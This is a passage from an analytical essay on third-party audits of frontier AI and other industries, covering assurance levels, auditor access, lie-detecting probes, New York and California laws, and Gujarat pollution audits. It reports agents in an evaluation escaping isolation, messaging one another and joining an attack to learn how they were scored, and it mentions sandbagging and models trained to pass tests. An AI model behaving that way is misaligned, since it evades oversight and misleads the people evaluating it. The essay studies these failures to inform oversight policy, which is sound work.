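| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and reasoning from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
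| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Sloppy work; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals and training data; any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
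| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Methods also differ by level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make limited attempts to break the safeguards, and interview key staff. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, check that the audited model is the one in use, and look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. From AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, with several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers.

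Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, only if large investments began soon.

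AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits both rely on the company being honest to some degree. AAL-1 auditors take its statements "largely at face value", and AAL-2 auditors assume that it is not actively deceiving them. If a company hid a dangerous capability, it might still pass either kind of audit, creating the same false reassurance that caused the harm in the invented audit law. So the audits that companies could readily commission in early 2026 were good only under an assumption that a sceptic has reason to doubt, and audits that relax it were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues concede that even AAL-1 falls short of what some other industries would call an audit.

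They still think it is better than leaving companies to assess themselves. For example, British and American government institutes found problems in pre-release testing that developers then fixed. If most faults are honest mistakes, an audit can be useful without detecting fraud. But a more demanding level does not by itself ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Auditors could spend years inside a company at AAL-3, find a serious danger, and have no power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues say auditing also needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

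### Finding facts and judging them

Buck Shlegeris (2026), of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, thinks this kind of proposal treats two different jobs as one. Some assessors produce facts, for instance by testing whether a model can find security flaws. Others analyse mostly existing evidence and judge whether it supports a conclusion, such as a company's claim that its model could not sabotage its work. He finds it "pretty weird" that people so often conflate the two, and names *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example.

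He suspects that the jobs need different skills and that one organisation may gain little by doing both. A specialist who breaks into computer networks may not be good at judging a company's whole case for safety. He also expects that, when AI becomes most dangerous, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. An audit would then depend mostly on how well the assessors examined the company's facts, and better tests of models would help only with the facts that outsiders produced.

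The distinction also matters for the assumption that outside testers can recognise a dangerous model. A tester may correctly report that a model failed to write a working cyberattack in a hundred attempts. Someone else must decide whether that result makes the model safe to release, given who will use it, with what tools, and how hard they will try. The experts in the 2023 survey could have had either testing or interpretation in mind, and trusting the testers gives little reason to trust the people who interpret the results.

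Shlegeris also distinguishes assessors by whether they publish the facts behind their conclusions. He uses "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions rely on facts they do not state, though he does not mean it as a criticism and expects to choose a milder term. The practice is meant to let the public learn something from secret evidence without exposing the secrets. He applies the term to a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but not to Redwood's own review of OpenAI's training methods. Assessors can also keep secrets of their own, as he says METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do in their tests of dangerous capabilities.

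Assessors who may use secret evidence can examine more, but outsiders see only the verdict and have to trust the assessors' competence and independence. Assessors who use only shareable evidence may know less, but outsiders can more easily spot mistakes in their reasoning and correct false reassurance.

A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared assessors to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In the commenter's account, the firm kept quiet about fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. An assessor who reports something damaging may similarly lose access to the company. Shlegeris agreed this was concerning, but said Redwood did not depend much on official relationships with developers.

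He lists further choices, two of which would change what a good mark means. The first is whether assessors judge how a developer handles today's risks or whether it is on course to handle later ones, which depends on contentious forecasts. The second is how they rate a company that withholds information. If they give their best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from withholding information. If they assume the worst, their ratings lose credibility. For example, AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found its ratings less credible.

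### How much an auditor needs to see

Researchers have argued most about access to the model itself. With black-box access, auditors can question a system and study its answers. White-box access lets them examine its internals, including its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and uses the system, such as its training data, documents and internal test results. An auditor with all of a model's weights could still know nothing about the data used to train it.

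Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and they stress its advantages. The company does not have to reveal its technology. One standard test can work on many systems, even after developers change their methods. The test is cheap enough to repeat often, and auditors can run it before release on situations that have not yet arisen. A bad answer is also clear evidence against the system that gave it, whereas evidence from a model's internals is harder to interpret.

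Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. A regulator first chooses a presumption, for example that a model is unsafe until the company shows otherwise, and then sets how often the test may reach the wrong answer. Suppose "unsafe" means responding harmfully to at least one request in a thousand. Auditors can test this without access to the model's internals. If they send it 3,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use and see no harmful answer, they can reject the presumption at the usual 5% level, since a model with that failure rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000).

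However, someone trying to misuse a model does not choose requests at random. Casper and colleagues point out that there are so many possible inputs that black-box testers must guess which ones matter, and such tests have missed jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Testers also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

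With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, study how it stores knowledge, and retrain it to see whether harmful abilities remain after safety training. Casper and colleagues propose ways for developers to allow this without losing control of the weights. Auditors could run any analysis they liked through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room under legal penalties for leaks.

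The two papers contradict each other less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice. Casper and colleagues do not deny that black-box tests are useful. The two groups mostly disagree about whether deep access should be routine. Cen and Alur doubt that it should, because auditors who must examine many systems cannot tailor their methods to each. Cen and Alur's main case study is a New York City law on bias in hiring software, where the harm shows up in the system's decisions. Casper and colleagues also consider dangerous abilities that might not appear when a system is prompted for them.

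Developers accept outside testing but want to limit it. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies should protect their training data and model weights. It describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready for public use, with deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's reasoning. This access goes beyond the black-box testing that Casper and colleagues saw as normal in January 2024 but is well short of white-box access.

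The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders extracted training data and details of a model's design through an ordinary public interface. But both sides in this dispute have interests. The Forum represents companies with secrets to protect, and three people who worked at Apollo Research, which tests models, co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

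### What extra access bought in three experiments

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much access matters compared with data and compute. Cen also co-wrote the earlier paper that treated black-box access as the minimum. In each experiment, a small neural network called a probe acted as the auditor. The team varied how many of the audited model's layers the probe could see, from the output inwards, how many queries or replies it could study (data), and how large it was (compute).

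In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small models. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap depends on a model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

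In the second experiment, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, which the team had chosen to look plausible. The team scored the probe by how often it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08 to the score, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05, so the average score with full access was still only about 0.7.

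The third experiment was the closest to an audit of a modern chatbot. The probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scoring scale, adding the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for some of the missing access but not all of it. With 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 it reached with 100 replies and one hidden layer. With 3,000 replies and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

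These results came from testing the probe on the kind of lie it was trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tested other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data generally made scores on the new kinds of lies slightly worse. For one kind, more access also lowered the score, and two of the models scored below 0.5. The team thinks this is probably because a probe with more information learned the peculiarities of the lies it had seen.

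An auditor in the same position would have had excellent test results and a detector that failed on a kind of lie nobody had thought to include. An audit can therefore give false reassurance even when the company is honest and the auditor has complete access. The 2024 survey's instruction to assume "well-executed" audits might not have led respondents to consider this kind of failure, because the auditor would have followed good practice throughout.

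The experiments support different audit rules for different purposes. A law on biased hiring software could achieve much of its aim by guaranteeing auditors enough queries and computing power. A law meant to catch companies that tamper with answers would achieve little without access beyond the final output. In some tasks, more data might make up for less access, so companies and auditors could trade one for the other. But the fairness and cheating experiments used tiny models, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the exact figures don't transfer to audits of frontier systems. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to weights, training data or company documents, which Casper and colleagues consider important. Goyal and colleagues do cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team with only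 black-box access did not.

### Two audits that fit the same sentence

Suppose two companies each commission a third-party audit of a powerful model before deploying it, as the 2023 statement recommended. The two invented audits below differ on every choice.

| Choice | Short audit | Long audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits and who pays | A consultancy that the company picks and pays | Two accredited teams that a public body assigns, paid from a levy on all developers |
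| Object | The model alone | The model, the company's written case for its safety, and the decisions behind its release |
| Access | Questions and answers, with all safeguards on | Weights in a secure room, a version without safeguards, training records and staff interviews |
| Timing | Once, in the two weeks before release | Over the four months before release, and again after each major update |
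| Standard | The consultancy's general impression | Written limits on what the model may help a novice to do |
| Who sees the findings | The company, which may publish a summary | A regulator sees everything; the auditors publish a summary that the company cannot edit |
| After a bad result | The company decides | No release until the model passes a new audit |

The short audit gives auditors less access than AAL-1 does, because they cannot turn off the safeguards. They could find that the model readily answers dangerous questions, which would be useful to a responsible company. They would probably miss abilities that the safeguards hide but a skilled attacker could bring out. They could not tell whether the company had trained the model to do well on their questions, or whether it later released a different version. The public might never hear of a serious finding.

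The long audit is roughly AAL-2 plus independent payment. Its auditors could retrain the model to look for dormant abilities, repeat the company's tests, and compare its stated policies with what staff describe. They could still miss an undisclosed training run or a careful fraud, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest they could also miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

The long audit could also do harm that the short one could not. Its auditors might leak the weights, or wrongly hold back a useful model for months. The levy and the delay might also favour the biggest firms. A legislator who is most worried about theft by a hostile state could reasonably prefer an audit with less access, while one who mainly fears that companies will hide problems would want more.

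Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, the short audit catches 20% of dangerous models, the long audit catches 80%, and neither fails a safe one. A model that passes the short audit still has an 8.2% chance of being dangerous (0.08 ÷ 0.98), barely below 10%, while one that passes the long audit has a 2.2% chance (0.02 ÷ 0.92). Both companies could truthfully announce that their model had passed a third-party audit, and a government told only that might treat the 8.2% risk as if it were 2.2%.

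## What happened when audits entered laws and company commitments

Lawmakers who want to require third-party audits have to choose one version of them. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. City officials finished writing its rules in April 2023, the month the survey of AI specialists began. The law covers software that employers use to select people for jobs and promotions. It targets discrimination, so it has little to do with the dangers of the most powerful models. But researchers and state officials have examined closely how it worked, and their findings show how the meaning of "audit" can change once officials have to define it.

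### What "bias audit" came to mean in New York City

Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners about the law between July and December 2023. By their account, the law was meant to work through publicity. Job-seekers would see the results and make better choices, and employers and software makers would build fairer systems to protect their reputations.

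The rules for Local Law 144 measure bias by comparing selection rates. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. That falls below the four-fifths guideline, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others. The audit need not cover age or disability.

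Some software gives candidates a score instead of passing or rejecting them. An earlier version of the rules compared the groups' average scores, and the final version compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither measure reliably detects bias, because both can miss other differences between the groups' scores. Suppose the software scores 100 men and 100 women. Fifty men get 90 and fifty get 40, while fifty women get 60 and fifty get 45. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, but an employer who interviews the 50 highest scorers will interview only men.

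Auditors had to decide much of the rest themselves. Cen and Alur note that the rules require "statistically significant" results without specifying a statistical model. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use made-up test data, but the rules do not explain how to construct it, and different methods could give very different results. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria that one team of auditors wrote for itself, which include how an employer controls the risk of bias and decides which harms to tackle first, though another auditor could lawfully check only the ratios.

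*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an audit's result can depend on the cut-off for selection. The researchers had GPT-3.5, by then an older language model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. When only applicants rated 5 counted as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly level. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor could have reported any of these patterns from the same ratings, depending on the cut-off.

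The most disputed question was which software the law covers. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use the same product and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

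Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments submitted in January 2023 on the last draft of the rules. Software vendors and hiring platforms found the law too broad, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Firms that sell audits favoured independence, arguing that it made audits trustworthy. Civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. These groups had wanted more scrutiny of hiring software, but they split over whether to revise the law or scrap it. One local coalition opposed it because it covered hiring software but not software that assigns work or disciplines staff.

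### Who complied, and who checked

In the first six months, Groves and colleagues found 19 published audits in a city with many thousands of employers. Five came from vendors, which had no duty to publish. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for evidence of compliance at 391 employers, as a job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The number of published audits had grown to at least 116 by early November 2024.

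A low count does not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit on its website may use no such software, may have judged itself exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can identify the employers that complied but not those that failed to. If half of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, about 9% of those had published an audit, but if only 20 used it, 90% had.

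Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have chosen not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue under federal law, and no federal rule protects employers that disclose such results. Nearly a year after the first AI audit law took effect, Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know whether it was reducing discrimination, increasing it, or making it harder to monitor.

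Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the spirit of the law but thought it was not working well. They disagreed about what an auditor was. Two who helped companies prepare refused the title because they believed an auditor should never give advice, while others sold advice along with their audits. Some employers had another internal department do the audit and called that independent. Vendors often held the data and did not want to release it. One client had no records of candidates' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily choose data that "would give stellar results".

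They also saw benefits. One said audits had made clients write down how their systems worked, and that staff had begun to talk about responsible use of AI. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Because they earned money from audits, their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

New York City officials were responsible for catching inadequate audits of hiring software, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called their enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The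 staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their software. The people who drafted the law probably share the blame. According to Wright and colleagues, enforcement depends on complaints, and the law gives the department no power to open investigations on its own initiative. But candidates can hardly complain about software that the employer never mentioned.

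The specialists who answered the 2024 survey had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. New York City made audits a legal requirement, but evidence from the auditors and the Comptroller indicates that they were neither reliably executed nor competently overseen for at least the first two years. A specialist could have predicted this outcome and still rated audits highly in the survey.

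### The duties that California and New York dropped

Attempts to require audits of the most powerful models went worse. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required third-party audits and made developers liable for some harms. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to it. A working group that Newsom had commissioned then recommended third-party assessment. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again with a milder bill, SB 53.

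In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits to SB 53 on the working group's advice, but delayed them until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. The committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. By September, legislators had cut the audit requirement, along with other provisions, "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's new analysis. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

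The 2023 survey statement called for audits of models before deployment, whereas the audits in SB 53 would have checked once a year whether a company had followed its own safety protocol. A developer could have passed with a weak protocol or failed with an ambitious one, so the requirement might have encouraged developers to promise less. An expert who wanted outsiders to test new models for dangerous abilities could have supported the 2023 statement and thought the SB 53 clause nearly useless. Another might have welcomed the clause because it could catch companies that ignored their own safety rules.

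The first version of New York State's RAISE Act required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify compliance, with annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One draft also required a review of the developer's internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, according to *AI Audits*, a September 2025 policy memo.

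Governor Kathy Hochul did not remove the audits from the act, though people have since blamed her for weakening it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* shows that the audits were already missing in June 2025, when the bill was awaiting her decision. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that in December 2025 she crossed out the original text and substituted language almost identical to SB 53. City & State (2025) reported the accusation that she had acted for wealthy AI developers. Legislative leaders won some concessions before she signed.

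In New York, only a duty to disclose survived. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". California requires the same transparency report. A developer that involved no outsiders can apparently comply by saying so.

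Other legislators kept audits in their bills. In 2025, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668 proposed yearly audits by outsiders with access to all the materials they reasonably needed. Developers would have had to publish the full report within 90 days, with justified redactions, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million. The Illinois bill called only for a "reputable" auditor, while the Michigan bill called for auditors with expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models. Under both bills, auditors would again have checked developers against the developers' own protocols.

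The European Union's AI Act requires outside audits of some high-risk systems, but according to *AI Audits* it imposes no general audit duty on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code calls for a report on each model that includes any available results from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, or explains why there are none. It also sets expectations for the evaluators' qualifications, access and freedom from interference. By September 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security.

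| Text | What outsiders examine | When | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Yearly | Yes, but employers judge whether they are covered |
| California, SB 53, July 2025 draft | Whether a developer follows its own safety protocol | Yearly from 2030 | Legislators removed the duty by September 2025 |
| New York State, RAISE Act, early drafts | Whether a developer complies with its safety obligations | Yearly | Legislators removed the duty by June 2025 |
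| Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, 2025 bills | Whether a developer follows its own safety protocol | Yearly | Yes, as proposed |
| EU Code of Practice | A model's risks and the developer's security | For the report on each model, with regular security reviews | No; a developer may explain why it has no outside results |

Supporters of "third-party audits" could count every text in the table as a success. But none of the texts both requires outsiders to test a powerful model before release and gives anyone the power to stop the release if the model fails.

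California's legislators also worked on rules for the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state from 2027 before carrying out a "covered audit", and to give details of their protocols. The state would keep any reports that people submitted about misconduct by an enrolled auditor, and share them with other agencies where enforcement required it. But a covered audit is one that another state statute requires, and SB 53 no longer requires any, so an audit that a frontier developer buys voluntarily would fall outside the scheme. SB 813, another bill from the 2025–26 session, would create a commission on AI standards and safety. A California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis quotes the bill's definition of an AI auditor as someone who audits "on behalf of a third party",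 whereas in the 2023 survey statement the auditor was the third party.

### Promises without a statute

The White House accord, a pledge that executives of six companies signed in September 2026, gives the companies a lot of room by allowing an outside "auditor or evaluator". A firm that runs one set of tests on one model is an evaluator, while an auditor in the sense of Brundage and colleagues would also examine the company's decisions and records. Anthropic and OpenAI went further by pledging to admit embedded evaluators, though the companies' control over what those evaluators publish was still in dispute in October.

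An embedded evaluator is also a compromise. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a large group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Someone who endorsed third-party audits in 2023 could have preferred either. In late November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still described how much authority auditors should have as unresolved, and mentioned federal bills that would require audits of frontier companies.

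The outside review of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach shows what a company may agree to under pressure. The three researchers had six days to answer seven questions. Brundage and colleagues allow weeks or months for their lowest assurance level, although investigating one incident is a narrower job than an audit.

Each of the terms limited either the investigation or what readers could learn from it. Fixed questions make it harder to follow an unexpected lead. Because the researchers could not query the main model involved, they could not test whether it would attack again under different instructions. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, so readers cannot be sure what is missing. A company may have good reasons to redact, since a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape, but readers cannot check those reasons either.

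The review was still useful because an outside body had described a serious failure at a leading developer in some detail, which few people could have expected in 2023. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. OpenAI also published its own account. But METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they had written and done, without new experiments on the main model.

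California's SB 53 did not require this review. Goyal and colleagues note that the law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach began inside an evaluation, so it did not trigger the reporting rule, and legislators had already removed the audit duty. The law would therefore have allowed OpenAI to refuse the three researchers access, or to offer them four questions instead of seven.

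### Changed minds, or disagreement from the start

Experts surveyed in 2023 may have shared a fairly definite idea of a good audit that lobbying then defeated. Most of those who fought over these laws were companies, campaigners and legislators, whereas the survey asked individual specialists, so this history does not prove that experts never really agreed about audits.

The record of SB 53 mostly supports that explanation. Legislators removed the audit requirement between July and September 2025. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final law also cut the fines for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports. Because the changes extended beyond audits, they look more like bargaining than a considered objection to audits. The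 2030 start date had already addressed the complaint that there were too few auditors. Legislators also seem to have been content with either version. The committee had unanimously passed the bill with audits, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the full Assembly passed it without them, 59 to 7.

Some people who believed in audits gave them up to get a bill passed. The memo *AI Audits* argues that removing audits makes it easier for companies to exaggerate their safety. Yet the "pragmatic baseline" it suggests for other states leaves out a standing audit duty, because legislators had been dropping such duties to get their bills passed. Under this baseline, regulators could order an outside evaluation after a trigger such as a safety incident or a big jump in capability. A survey would count this position as support for audits, though a legislator would conclude from it that a bill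 could do without them.

New York City's experience is harder to attribute to changing politics. Before the law took effect, groups that wanted a tougher law and companies that wanted a weaker one were already arguing in public comments about which software to cover and who could be an auditor. After it took effect, the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed still disagreed about independence, although they all worked with the same rules. Their interests had not changed, and they disagreed about points that the phrase "third-party audit" leaves open.

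OpenAI fits both explanations. The 2023 survey took its statement on model audits from OpenAI's plan, and the company has paid outside assessors since. In 2025, during the debate over SB 53, it also complained about regulation "stifling innovation", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The complaint was about regulation in general, so it does not show that OpenAI objected to the audit clause. But a company can sincerely favour audits that it commissions and still resist audits that a state can compel, and its interests will affect which kind it calls reasonable. If this is true of OpenAI, it never supported everything that a reader of the survey might have taken "audit" to include, and it need not have changed its mind.

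Nobody appears to have asked the 2023 respondents about the exact clause that California dropped. Their answers could separate the two explanations. If nearly all of them supported the clause, lobbying would be the better explanation for its removal. If they split over the 2030 date, or over judging companies by their own protocols, there would have been a real disagreement despite the 98% figure.

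Under either explanation, expert endorsement would still not establish that audits are robustly good, because experts who campaign for audits do not control which law results. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of producing a strong law worth +10, a 50% chance of producing a weak law worth −1 because it gives false reassurance, and a 30% chance of producing nothing. The campaign's expected value is +1.5, but it has a 50% chance of leaving the world slightly worse off.

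## What happened when endorsed practices were tested for their effects

The −1 for a weak law in that example is invented, but economists have measured what a weak audit law for factories does in practice. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire outside auditors every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that compared this system with a reformed version.

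### One requirement, two kinds of audit

The High Court of Gujarat created the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing, and it included safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI bill. Each audit team needed four qualified members and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports and close a plant that filed none. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, and hardly anyone checked the results.

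The rules required auditors to visit a plant in three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimated that this cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in their study. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

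The experiment covered the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this type of auditor. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the reformed system and left 240 under the old one. Under the reform, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

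Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits. The auditors had wrongly reported another 29% as within the limits. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of these readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures to show plants narrowly passing.

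The reform cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Assuming auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, about a third of the readings they passed under the old system were over the limit (29 out of 85), compared with about 8% under the reform (5.4 out of 67). A reading picked at random under the old system had a 44% chance of being over the limit, so a pass gave the regulator very little information.

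Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and the reformed audit systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared readings from the same firm, those from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to pass. The reform therefore did not work by recruiting more honest people, since auditors who filed convenient figures for clients who paid them could evidently file accurate ones for somebody else.

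About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

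Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of violations where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants therefore seem to have responded to accurate reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

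Both groups had third-party audits throughout. In each year, between 64% and 74% of the plants in each group submitted a report, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance, so an official who only counted audits would have thought the two systems worked equally well. The groups differed in who chose the auditor, who paid, who checked the results, and whether the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The 2023 survey statement mentioned none of these. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not separate their effects. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy mattered, since reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that pay began.

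The experiment had no group of plants without audits, so it cannot show whether the old audits were better or worse than none. False reassurance does harm only if somebody believes it, and the regulator's staff thought the reports were useless and reviewed them as a formality. The old audits may therefore have been more a waste of money than a danger, though they would have been more dangerous under a government that trusted them.

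### What the insiders already knew

Before the experiment, the regulators, auditors and plants had all told the researchers that the old audits were unreliable, and they were right. This counts in favour of trusting experts, especially because the three groups had different interests and the auditors were criticising their own trade.

They were also answering a much easier question than the 2023 respondents. They had worked for years with one system and could see the prices, the reports and what the regulator did with them. The 2023 respondents had hardly any feedback of this kind.

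The insiders knew the audit system was bad, but it had run for more than a decade without a fix. Industry had gone to court to scrap the audits, on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up the reports. The insiders' agreement also didn't establish what would work instead. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

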